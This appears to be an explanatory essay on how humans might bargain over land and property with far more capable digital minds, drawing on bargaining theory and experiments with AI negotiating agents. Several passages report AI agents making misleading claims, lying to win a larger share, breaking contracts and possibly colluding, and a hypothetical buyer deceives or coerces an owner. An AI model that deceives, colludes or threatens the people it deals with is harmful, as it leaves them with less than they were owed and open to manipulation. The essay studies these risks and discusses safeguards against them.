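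Shulman and Bostrom's compromise suits humans only if extra wealth soon stops doing them much good, but people who gain little from extra wealth would have little reason to sell anything they were fond of. If human welfare instead kept rising with the logarithm of wealth, every home would have a price, though sometimes an absurdly high one.

Digital minds could persuade owners who refuse money by offering them something better, such as new medical technology. A woman who would refuse a billion dollars for her farm might trade it for another 50 years of health if she couldn't get them any other way.

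Most of what digital minds want is easier to buy than a family farm, though. Shares in a power company are interchangeable, so nobody is sentimental about a particular one, and a seller who changes her mind can buy another. Computers can run almost anywhere with electricity and a way to keep cool, so a buyer who can't have one farm can usually build next to it, as in Mason County.

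## What happens when information is private or many owners must agree?

A digital mind may fail to buy a farm even if it would pay more than the owner would accept. One reason is the cost of bargaining, which the Coase theorem assumes is zero. AI could greatly reduce that cost, but each side would still gain by hiding how much it wants the deal, which can also prevent a sale. This problem gets worse when a buyer needs land from many owners at once.

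### What could AI agents make cheaper?

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI agents that search, negotiate and buy things on people's behalf. Such an agent could read every document about a property, ask for dozens of quotes at once, and keep checking afterwards that the other side was doing what it promised. Human negotiators get tired and want to finish, but an AI agent's main cost is computing power, so it can run many negotiations at once and continue each one for months. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that starts haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

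The savings would matter most for small deals, whose gains lawyers' and surveyors' fees can easily wipe out.

Easier negotiation also creates new problems. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI-written job applications can overwhelm employers and make it harder for them to find the right person. A farmer who received a thousand offers a day would need her own agent just to read them. Sellers may also respond to clever shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the arrival of the internet, which many economists had expected to eliminate them.

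People may also break their promises. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether AI agents could solve this problem by writing their own contracts. Two copies of the same AI model each had to cross a small board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player had to give up a chip of that colour. One player started with red chips and the other with blue. A player got 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for each chip left over. On some boards each player needed the other's chips, on others only one did, and on the rest neither did. Six models played 80 boards.

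The players could promise to pay for each other's squares, but at first nothing enforced these promises. On average they failed to pay 32% of the time, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for one of the Qwen models.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players agree on a contract before the game. In one version, a separate AI judge turned the agreement into code that moved the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where the players needed each other, both players reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded one and only 46% with one in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts seem to have made the players complacent. They often refused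 further trades because they thought the contract already covered everything, when it usually didn't.

On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised that player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's score. This is mildly encouraging for humans who expect to be the weaker party. However, without contracts, no model ever found a deal on these boards that left both players better off than not trading, even though the weaker player could have offered something in return for help. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, so newer ones would probably do better. The game was also easier than buying land in one respect, because it had no hidden information, which Wyse and colleagues left for later work.

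### Why do worthwhile sales fail when values are secret?

Suppose a field is worth between nothing and $1 million to its owner, and an amount in the same range to a digital mind. Each party knows its own value for the field, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any amount in that range.

Say the field is worth $400,000 to the owner and $600,000 to the digital mind. Both would gain from a sale at any price in between. But the owner has a reason to ask for more than $400,000, since she makes more money if the digital mind accepts, though she risks losing the sale. The digital mind has the same reason to offer less than $600,000. If both hold out for too good a price, the sale falls through.

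Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rules can prevent this. Whatever the rules, if both sides do what is best for themselves, some worthwhile sales will fail. The theorem assumes that:

- each side's value is private and tells nothing about the other's
- the two ranges overlap, and any value within a range is possible
- both sides care only about their average gain, and either can walk away
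- nobody subsidises the deal

Figueroa's *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) describes the theorem as showing that hidden information is itself a fundamental transaction cost. Faster agents and cheaper lawyers don't reduce this cost.

Myerson and Satterthwaite cover every possible way of bargaining by imagining a go-between. Each side truthfully tells the go-between what the property is worth to it, and the go-between then bargains for both sides exactly as they would have done themselves. If a side could gain by lying to the go-between, it could also have gained by bargaining differently, and would already have done so. The proof therefore only has to show that no go-between can both get honest answers and complete every worthwhile sale.

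One way to get honest answers is to keep each side's answer from affecting its own price. The go-between could charge the digital mind the owner's figure and pay the owner the digital mind's figure. In the example, the digital mind would pay $400,000 and the owner would receive $600,000, so someone else would have to put in $200,000. Averaged over all possible values, the shortfall and the gain from sales are both about $167,000 per negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

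Without a subsidy, the best method for this example is fairly simple. Each side writes down a price. If the digital mind's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the owner keeps the field. Let *s* be the field's value to the owner and *b* its value to the digital mind, both in millions of dollars. If both play well, then

owner's price = ⅔*s* + ¼

digital mind's price = ⅔*b* + 1/12

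The digital mind's price is higher than the owner's only when *b* exceeds *s* by more than ¼, or $250,000. If the field is worth $400,000 to the owner and $600,000 to the digital mind, the owner writes about $517,000 and the digital mind about $483,000, so there is no sale and they miss out on a gain of $200,000. If the field were worth $700,000 to the digital mind, it would write $550,000 and get the field for about $533,000.

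If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain would be about $167,000 per negotiation. The best method achieves about $141,000, or 84.375% of the maximum (Schottmüller 2023, *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*). About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these would have gained the least, so only about 16% of the value is lost.

The loss depends on how likely each value is. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a recent proof that, with one buyer and one seller, the best method always secures at least half of the possible gains. So hidden values can waste a lot, but they never make such bargaining useless.

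The theorem applies only if there is some doubt about whether a sale is worthwhile. If everyone knew that no owner in a town would refuse $1 million and that every digital mind would pay at least $2 million, every plot would sell at a fixed price of $1.5 million. But the range of owners' minimum prices will often overlap the range of buyers' maximum prices, even when the buyers are enormously rich. Some owners would refuse any price, and however much a buyer would enjoy having a farm, the most it will pay for one depends on what the next farm costs.

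Hidden values also give an advantage to whoever owns the field first. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that even the most efficient bargaining is biased towards leaving things as they are, at least when values are evenly spread, as they are here. Whether the human or the digital mind owns the field first, it changes hands only if the other values it at least $250,000 more than the owner does. So initial ownership matters even for property too cheap to affect anybody's wealth.

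### Could digital minds prove what they would pay?

Digital minds might be able to show each other their code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on agents that disclose private information only if the other side will use it cooperatively. Such disclosure can produce efficient deals where ordinary bargaining fails. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code may be impractical.

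Verifying how much each party values the field is harder still when one party is human, because nobody can read the farmer's brain. A digital mind could inspect the AI agent that negotiates for her, but she may have told her agent that the field is worth $600,000 when it is worth $400,000 to her. If the digital mind revealed how much it values the field and she did not, she could ask for almost that amount. Every worthwhile sale would then go through, but the digital mind would gain almost nothing, so it would have no reason to reveal anything.

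Schottmüller's stranger solution is for both sides to know less about how much the property is worth to them. Suppose the owner learns only whether her field is worth more or less than $667,000 to her, and the digital mind learns only whether the field is worth more or less than $333,000 to it. They trade at $500,000 if her value is in the lower group and its value is in the higher one. This achieves 89% of the possible gains from trade, and slightly finer groups achieve 97.5%, because each side has less private information to misrepresent. But an owner could sell a field for $500,000 without realising that it was worth $600,000 to her. That risk might suit a company with thousands of fields, which can average out its mistakes, but not someone selling her home.

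### Ten owners and one buyer

A buyer that needs several plots has to bargain with several owners without knowing how much each values their plot. Suppose a digital mind wants to run a cable across ten neighbouring plots, each worth $100,000 to its owner. It would pay $1.5 million for all ten but nothing for nine. Buying all ten would create $500,000 of value. If each owner asks for $150,000, the digital mind can just afford it. If each asks for $160,000, the total is $1.6 million and the deal fails, even though each owner asked for only $10,000 more than an equal share of what the buyer could pay.

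Buying the plots one at a time is riskier. Suppose the digital mind has paid nine owners 110 each and cleared their land. If it can't buy the tenth plot, it can only resell the other nine for 500 in total. It would therefore pay up to 1,000 for the tenth, so every owner has a reason to want to be last.

An owner who refuses may not be bluffing, though, and the digital mind can't tell from the refusal alone. If the tenth plot is worth 700 to her, the ten plots are worth 1,600 to their owners, and it is better that the deal fails.

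Miceli and Segerson (2006), in *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings*, conclude that holdouts are inevitable without eminent domain. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, give a more general result for yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They assume that how much each person values the outcome is private and independent of everyone else's valuation. Under mild conditions, the chance of reaching an efficient agreement then falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that agreement is efficient.

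Suppose a thousand owners each value their plots at somewhere between 50 and 150, and a buyer would pay up to 120 per plot. The average plot is worth about 100 to its owner, so the purchase would almost certainly create value. But any owner can claim that hers is worth 150 with little risk, because one claim in a thousand barely affects whether the deal goes through. To make honesty worthwhile, the buyer would have to pay every owner about 150, which is more than a plot is worth to it. A single owner has to be more careful, because her exaggeration could easily prevent the sale.

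A buyer avoids this problem if it can afford the highest price any owner might want. That may be partly why the developers in Salem Township bought from so many owners. Even that wouldn't work if one essential owner refused to sell at any price.

### Who holds out in experiments?

Small groups in laboratories do better than this theory might suggest. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reports that buyers in earlier experiments failed to assemble the land 9.8% of the time on average, with failure rates ranging from 0% to 59.4%. *A Laboratory Study of Holdout and Efficiency in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues) found that holding out was common and profitable on average, yet nearly all the deals went through when there were several rounds of negotiation. But in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl* (Cadigan, Schmitt and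 colleagues), where the buyer faced between one and four sellers, the buyer earned less when there were more of them.

In most of the early experiments, the land was always worth more to the buyer and sellers earned nothing by keeping it, so refusing to sell was never the right outcome. Winn and McCarter's *Who's Holding Out?* (2017) made the test fairer to owners by making each seller's plot worth between 50 and 100 points to her, and a pair of plots worth between 100 and 250 to the buyer. In about a third of the negotiations, the sellers valued the plots more than the buyer did. The buyer made offers to two sellers for up to five rounds, and each round without a deal reduced everyone's earnings by 5%.

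In one version, the buyer needed both sellers to agree. In another, it could force a sale, after which both sides could spend money to influence the price, as they would in court. The groups lost 18.8% of the available value without compulsory purchase and 19.4% with it. An earlier draft, Winn and McCarter (2016), has slightly lower totals and shows where the losses came from:

| Cause of loss | Without compulsory purchase | With compulsory purchase |
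|---|---|---|
| Delay | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| Worthwhile purchases that failed | 2.7% | 0% |
| Purchases that reduced total value | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Spending on the price dispute | None | 13.7% |

Compulsory purchase almost eliminated delay, but buyers and sellers then spent nearly as much fighting over the price as they had lost to delay. Each should have spent about 5 points on a dispute but spent almost 16. Real disputes can be just as wasteful. Winn and McCarter mention that the city of Modesto, California, took a strip of land for $120,000 and spent $180,000 on legal fees.

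The totals were similar, but they also fell on different people. The average plot was worth 75 points to its seller, but she received at most 60 in a forced sale, before her legal costs.

Buyers caused much of the delay when they couldn't force a sale. Sellers rejected offers they would have gained from 22.6% of the time, but three in five of the buyers' last offers were lower than would have maximised the buyers' own expected profit. Winn and McCarter call this "buyer holdout".

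Even a buyer who calculated perfectly would offer too little for every worthwhile sale to go through. With only one round of negotiation, a buyer who valued the pair at 175 would do best to offer each seller 75. Both sellers would accept only 25% of the time, although the purchase would be worthwhile 87.5% of the time. If digital minds bargain to maximise their profits, they will lose some good deals by making low offers, and giving them the power to force sales would reward them for doing so.

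The participants were students playing for small sums, and two sellers are far fewer than the large groups in Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem. Cunningham (2013) compared actual land sales in Seattle and found that land bought for a successful assembly cost 18% more than similar land. The premium is modest, but the comparison can't include assemblies that never happened because the owners asked for too much.

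### How can a buyer get round a holdout?

The simplest remedy is for the buyer to have another property it could buy. In another version of Winn and McCarter's experiment, the buyer could purchase a different plot worth only 80% as much to it. The loss fell to 10.1%, and sellers turned down profitable offers in only 6.7% of cases. Buyers also made better offers. Every owner could still refuse, in which case the buyer went elsewhere, as happened in Mason County.

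Contingent contracts also preserve full consent. The buyer pays nobody unless every owner signs. If nine owners have agreed to 110 each, the digital mind has spent nothing yet, so it would pay at most 510 for the tenth plot instead of 1,000. DeSantis and colleagues describe an experiment by Kitchens and Roomets in which the gains from contingent contracts and eminent domain differed by only 1.5%. But Winn and McCarter's buyers also had contingent contracts and still lost a lot of value through delay, so these contracts keep the buyer from getting stuck with only some of the plots, but they don't make anyone agree quickly.

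A buyer can also keep its plans secret. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that owners wouldn't raise their prices. AI agents could easily do this, using a different false name for each plot. Each owner can still refuse, but her consent is less informed because she doesn't know that her plot is one of ten or what it will become. Secrecy can also backfire, as when Delsia Bare refused to sell partly because the buyer was secretive.

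Self-assessed taxes take away each owner's veto over a sale. Owners declare a price for their property, pay tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that much. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed such a tax on most private property in *Radical Markets* (2018). DeSantis and colleagues explain how to set the tax so that owners tell the truth. Suppose an owner has a 10% chance of getting a buyer. Adding $1,000 to her declared price would bring her an extra $100 on average, so the tax on that $1,000 should be $100. She then gains nothing by exaggerating, and if she declares too little, she may lose her land for less than it is worth to her.

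DeSantis and colleagues tested this with one buyer and four sellers. The tax raised the rate of successful assembly by more than half and the gains from trade by 124%, although sellers overstated their values more often than the theory predicts.

This is a liability rule in which the owner sets the price. It suits a landlord with many similar flats, but it would be harsh on someone who doesn't want to sell at all. If she declared $50 million to keep buyers away, even a 1% tax would cost her $500,000 a year. Rich digital minds would make this worse, because they would increase the chance that someone will buy, and the tax rate has to rise with that chance.

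DeSantis and colleagues also tested a tax that lets an owner refuse any offer, but makes the refused offer the new taxable value of her land. It too raised the rate of successful assembly by more than half, but the increase in total gains was not statistically significant. Under this tax, a digital mind could force an owner off her land by making a huge offer it expected her to refuse, then waiting until she couldn't pay the tax.

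The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rick Hills proposed in 2008 that neighbours should decide by majority vote whether to sell. A single owner then can't block the sale, but she can lose her home against her will. A vote can also approve a sale that destroys value. Suppose the digital mind offers 140 for each of the ten plots. Six are worth 100 each to their owners, and four are worth 250 each. The sale passes by six votes to four, although the plots are worth a total of 1,600 to the owners and only 1,500 to the buyer.

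Votes would need a further safeguard if the buyer could own land in the district. A digital mind that had already bought six of the ten plots could vote to sell itself the other four cheaply. Majority voting would be much more consensual if every owner bound by it had agreed to it before any buyer appeared and had been free to stay out.

### Which needs depend on one particular set of owners?

Holdouts are a problem only when a buyer needs several holdings together and can't use others instead. Winn and McCarter's example is a road through mountains with a single pass, where any owner along the pass can block the road by refusing to sell. They think eminent domain may be justified there, but the case for it is much weaker if there is a second pass, even a longer one.

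Most of what digital minds would want is more like the second case. A data centre needs adjoining plots, but usually it doesn't matter which ones. Very fast minds might care more about being close together. Signals take about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which would feel like 10 seconds to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human. But there are many places where they could live near each other.

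Shares and electricity, which have many buyers and sellers, are even easier to buy. Schottmüller cites research showing that the losses from hidden values disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because no single trader can move the price much.

Land for power lines, water pipes and fibre cables is harder to buy, because it has to form an unbroken strip. Even so, there are often several possible routes. A real bottleneck might be a narrow valley, the only river that can cool a large site, or a set of patents without which nobody can make a certain chip. For some digital minds, it might be the rights to their own software, if a developer still holds them, because nobody else could supply the code that makes them who they are.

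Copyright involves millions of owners, but an AI developer rarely needs them all to agree. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) count about 280 licensing deals between rights-holders and AI companies. They suggest that AI agents could also negotiate for individual writers and artists, but warn that the agents might collude. Collusion would hurt buyers if it stopped competing sites from undercutting each other. But it could help the ten owners whose plots the digital mind needs together, because a single agent acting for all of them would see that asking for 1,600 loses the sale.

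A digital mind that just wants as much computing power as possible has no holdout problem, even if it wants every field in the county. Each field lets it add some computing power, so one owner's refusal doesn't make the other fields less useful.

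## Can humans get a fair price from minds that out-think them?

Even a digital mind that would be happy with any field in the county has to agree on a price with an owner. Suppose again that an owner would sell her plot for $100,000 or more and that a digital mind would pay up to $160,000. If she sells for $101,000, she is only slightly better off than if she had kept it. If digital minds bought most human property at prices like that, the owners would have agreed to every sale but gained almost nothing from any of them.

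A digital mind could push the price towards $100,000 in several ways:

- **Knowledge.** It may know her minimum, or something about the plot that she doesn't, while she can only guess at its maximum.
- **Skill.** It may be better at choosing offers, making arguments and judging when to wait.
- **Alternatives.** It may have less to lose than she does if they fail to agree.

An owner who values her plot at $100,000 can refuse any lower offer, however brilliant the digital mind is, so its skill alone can't leave her worse off than if she had kept the plot. But if another buyer would have paid $140,000 and she never finds out, selling at $101,000 costs her $39,000.

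The guarantee also fails if the buyer deceives her. Suppose the digital mind falsely tells her the county is about to build a waste dump next door. She decides the plot is now worth only $70,000 to her and sells it for $80,000, thinking she got a good deal when she actually lost $20,000.

AI negotiators already mislead each other, though this doesn't always get them a better deal. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had copies of the same AI model haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. In some trials, only one side knew the other's price limit. The better-informed side rarely lied outright but often made misleading claims, and it still got the smaller share of the surplus. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a seller who knew the buyer's limit, it got only 29% of the surplus because it moved towards the uninformed buyer's extreme offers.

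Better negotiators probably won't waste their knowledge like this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model to maximise its profit, which made it both tougher and less honest. In one case, a trained seller's average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money on average. The untrained buyer had access to its limit and could have refused. A weak negotiator can therefore end up worse off than with no deal, even when it is free to say no.

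### What a better agent was worth in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the value of negotiating skill in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each got a $100 budget and let AI agents trade for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking with the employees.

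Four versions of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and people later handed over the goods their agents had sold in it. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

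| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating of deals | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average item sold for $20.05, so a better agent was worth to a seller about 13% of the price. The gap was sometimes much bigger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

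On the fairness scale, 1 and 7 meant that a deal was unfair to one side or the other, and 4 was the middle. Participants gave their ratings after seeing the results of all four markets, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. People with the weaker agent therefore lost money and, on average, didn't notice.

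Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked for in their interviews. If that holds more widely, an owner can't make up for an agent's weakness by giving it better instructions.

Applying the 13% to farms would be a mistake. The participants were volunteers from an AI company selling things like ping-pong balls to their colleagues, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. The price estimates also cover only completed deals, so they may partly reflect Opus's ability to find keener buyers. Both sides used Claude, so the experiment didn't directly test how a person would do if she bargained for herself against a much cleverer mind.

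### How do people do against AI negotiators?

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *PieArena*. MBA students who had just finished a negotiation course tried to sell a property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. Across the 68 analysed sessions, the students got an average of 39.7% of the surplus. For the $100,000 plot, that would mean a price of about $124,000, compared with $130,000 for an equal split.

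Another group of students negotiated salary and several other terms of a job offer with GPT-5. They got 53.8% of the surplus, a lead small enough that it could be due to chance. They had just been coached for this kind of negotiation, so it isn't clear whether the coaching or the task explains the difference. A landowner might do better by bargaining over the moving date and a replacement home as well as the price, since each side can give way on what it cares about less.

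These students lost by a modest margin to a model much weaker than the best of late 2026. AI negotiators have also improved fast. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 test of a similar sale, found that human pairs settled halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, while two small OpenAI models drifted to the seller's minimum even when they were selling.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with AI models in a game of trading coloured chips. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and the language models up to 62%. But people played only with people and models only with copies of themselves, so the similar scores don't show that people could bargain equally well against a model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often offered more chips than it asked for. That works well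 among equally generous copies, but a greedier opponent could exploit it.

People also bargain differently when they know the other side is a machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people, mostly students, divide 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. Participants offered another person about 42 points on average and the AI about 38. They accepted offers of less than half about equally often from a person (85%) and from the AI (86%).

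In another version, the AI's earnings could go to one of the other participants, and people accepted 98% of its unequal offers. Digital minds with interests of their own might benefit from the same sympathy. An owner may accept less for her field if she thinks the buyer will really enjoy it, which would give an unconscious AI a reason to pretend that it would.

A buyer's skill at persuasion may be more dangerous to a seller than its skill at haggling, because persuasion can lower the minimum price she will accept. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These results may not carry over to land sales, because someone's view on a tax is easier to shift than her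 attachment to her home. But a buyer that trained its negotiator only to close deals could unintentionally teach it to lie. In *PieArena*'s contests between AI models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share.

### What happens if they don't agree?

Even if the owner hires an agent as clever as the buyer, the price will still depend on what each side is left with if bargaining fails, which economists call the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash proposed that equally good bargainers should each gain the same amount over their disagreement points, at least when only money is at stake. That puts the price halfway between the least the owner would accept and the most the buyer would pay.

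| If they don't agree | Least she would accept | Most it would pay | Halfway price |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the plot and it buys nothing | $100,000 | $160,000 | $130,000 |
| It buys another plot and gains $40,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $110,000 |
| She sells to someone else for $140,000 | $140,000 | $160,000 | $150,000 |

In the middle row, the digital mind gets a better price without outwitting anyone. Buyers who can build almost anywhere have this advantage over most farmers. An owner gains just as much from having another serious buyer.

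Nash's solution leaves out the haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two people who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, when both lose out from delay. A slice received one round later is worth a fraction δ<sub>1</sub> of its current value to the first person and δ<sub>2</sub> to the second.

Call the first person's share *P* when it is her turn to propose. When it is the second person's turn, he has to offer her δ<sub>1</sub>*P*, or she will wait for her own turn. That leaves him 1 − δ<sub>1</sub>*P*. So on her turn she has to offer him δ<sub>2</sub>(1 − δ<sub>1</sub>*P*), which is what waiting is worth to him, and she keeps the rest:

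*P* = 1 − δ<sub>2</sub>(1 − δ<sub>1</sub>*P*)

Solving this gives the formula in Vidal's *Rubenstein Bargaining Solution*:

*P* = (1 − δ<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>2</sub>)

He accepts at once, because neither can gain by waiting. If a round's delay costs each of them 10% of the value, the one who proposes first gets about 53%. This advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter. If the human's impatience is *r*<sub>h</sub> per year and the digital mind's is *r*<sub>d</sub>, her share approaches

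*r*<sub>d</sub> / (*r*<sub>h</sub> + *r*<sub>d</sub>)

So the more impatient the digital mind is compared with her, the more she gets.

### Would thinking faster help the buyer?

Suppose a woman is selling a plot to a digital mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human, and each of them values something 3% less for every year they experience waiting for it. The digital mind experiences 1,000 years in each calendar year, so its impatience per calendar year is 1,000 times hers. Her share of the $60,000 surplus is then 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. She sells the plot for $159,940, and the buyer keeps $60 of the surplus.

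This example only illustrates the formula and gives no reason to expect fast minds to be easy to bargain with. A digital mind might not discount the future at all. If it did, it could pause itself until her reply arrived, so that no time passed for it, or have a slower agent bargain for it. It could also buy another plot while she was thinking.

Interest rates would weaken the effect too. If both sides can borrow and lend at 5% a year, waiting a year for a sum of money costs each of them 5%, however long the year feels. They would then be equally impatient for money and would split the surplus roughly in half.

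Rubinstein also considered what happens if each round costs a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the pie. If the first proposer has the lower cost, they get everything. The owner might lose an afternoon each round, while the digital mind loses less than a cent. A digital mind that made the first offer would then pay only $100,000. So the same paper can support opposite predictions about fast minds, depending on whether the cost of each round is fixed or a fraction of the pie.

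Real bargainers don't follow the bargaining model closely. In the Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues, bargaining lasted at most three rounds and delay reduced the players' payoffs. Selfish, perfectly rational players would have opened by offering the other side 16 of the 100 points, but only one person ever did. GPT-5.4 was no closer to the theory, opening with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 cases.

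Patience seems to matter a lot in bargaining between AI agents, at least when someone tells them how patient to be. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models buying and selling goods. In the main experiment, each model's instructions gave both sides' discount factors, the δs in Rubinstein's formula. These accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares.

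An owner who needs money by Friday could therefore tell her agent to bargain as if she could wait for years. Liang and Xu find that choosing well how patient the agent should act can raise the owner's real payoff, but the best choice depends on the model and on which side it represents. An agent told to act patient may also miss her deadline.

### When the buyer could take the land

If a buyer can take the plot when the owner refuses to sell, refusing no longer guarantees that she keeps it. This changes her disagreement point, the outcome she gets if they don't reach a deal.

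Power companies, such as those in Pennsylvania and Georgia, are in this position when they need land for lines to data centres. They can first offer to buy an easement, a right to run a line across someone's land. If the owner refuses, the government might force a sale, as law professor Aaron Walayat explains in *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers* (2026). The taking must be for "public use", and the owner must get "just compensation".

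Suppose a digital mind could have the $100,000 plot condemned in the same way. A court would award the owner $90,000, and the case would cost her $10,000 and the digital mind $20,000. If she refuses to sell, she ends up with $80,000, so she should accept anything above that. A forced sale would cost the digital mind $110,000, so it won't offer more than that for a voluntary one. The price halfway between those limits is $95,000, which is less than the plot is worth to her.

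| If she refuses | Least she would accept | Most it would pay | Halfway price |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the plot | $100,000 | $160,000 | $130,000 |
| It takes the plot for $90,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 | $95,000 |
| It tries, with a 50% chance of failing | $85,000 | $145,000 | $115,000 |
| It takes the plot for $130,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 | $135,000 |

The threat works only if the owner believes the digital mind would carry it out. In the second row, she has reason to believe this, because a forced sale would leave the digital mind $50,000 better off than walking away. If the case would cost the digital mind more than $70,000, it would do better to walk away, so she could ignore the threat.

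The third row shows why the law on public use matters even to owners who never go to court. Walayat describes how Mississippi's supreme court rejected a forced sale in 1984 because the power line would have run into Louisiana without serving anyone in Mississippi. But the top courts of South Dakota and Vermont have allowed power companies to take land for lines that served at least some customers in the state. Owners with a good chance of winning such a case can hold out for a higher price.

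The last row shows that a power to take doesn't always lower the price. If courts awarded generous enough compensation, the threat of a forced sale could even help the owner. But a court that tries to award market value will often award less than the owner would willingly accept, especially for a home.

A digital mind that could ignore the courts would have a far stronger threat. If seizing the plot would cost it a total of $30,000 and the owner couldn't stop it, it would pay her no more than $30,000, and she might be glad to get $15,000. The deed would record a voluntary sale, but the threat could make her agreement invalid.

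### What would protect the seller?

One safeguard is to give human sellers agents as capable as the buyers'. In Project Deal, the benefit of having Opus was about the same for buyers and sellers, so the gains would roughly cancel out if everyone had it. But a digital buyer may be more capable than any agent a farmer can afford, which is a reason to fund her agent publicly or make the buyer pay for it. The farmer would also need to know whether her agent was acting in her interest, because an agent that is itself a digital mind hoping to buy land may prefer land to be cheap.

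An agent can serve an owner well only if it understands what she wants. One participant in Project Deal ended up buying a snowboard identical to one he already owned. More supervision won't necessarily help, though. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) compared AI agents that bargain on their own with AI advisers and coaches that leave the decisions to people, and people did better with the agents. A sensible compromise is to let an agent haggle but leave the final decision about a home to the owner.

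She could also give it a minimum price that it cannot change. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted deals that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% or less for the stronger groups. A simple program that rejected every losing deal would have prevented this. A fixed minimum would also help against persuasion, if she set it before the buyer started talking to her.

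Sellers need more protection when a contract includes promises about the future. A digital mind might offer a farmer food for life, or promise to keep farming her land. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of trials, depending on the model and situation. Instructions not to cheat, or penalties for cheating, reduced this to 2.8–13.1%. A seller would still be safer if the buyer had to put the money for its promises in a trust before she moved out.

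Disclosure rules could require buyers to say who they are, what they plan to do with the land and what they know about it. This would expose the lie about the waste dump, if someone checked. But requiring buyers to reveal everything could go too far. A digital mind that spent a fortune discovering lithium under a field would have little reason to look for more if it had to tell the owner before making an offer. Accurate price information may not be enough either. The people in Project Deal saw what their belongings had sold for in all four markets and still rated the deals as equally fair.

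Auctions require less of the seller. Suppose three digital minds would pay up to $160,000, $150,000 and $120,000 for her plot. If they bid openly against each other, the price rises until the second mind drops out at about $150,000. She only has to set a reserve price of $100,000 or more, without guessing the bidders' maximums or out-arguing them. If all the bidders know about lithium under the plot, their competition will raise the price even if she doesn't know about it.

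But auctions work only if the bidders compete. If two of the three agreed to stay away, the third could buy the plot at the owner's reserve price. Copies of the same digital mind might collude without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do. Auctions also do little for an owner whose plot only one buyer wants.

The law could instead set a minimum price. A floor of $130,000 would guarantee this owner half of the surplus. It would also stop her from selling to a digital mind that could pay only $120,000, even though both would gain. Officials don't know either side's limit, so they would probably tie the floor to market value. That would prevent the worst deals, such as a sale at half the going rate, but it wouldn't get her a share of the enormous gains that a digital mind might make from the land.

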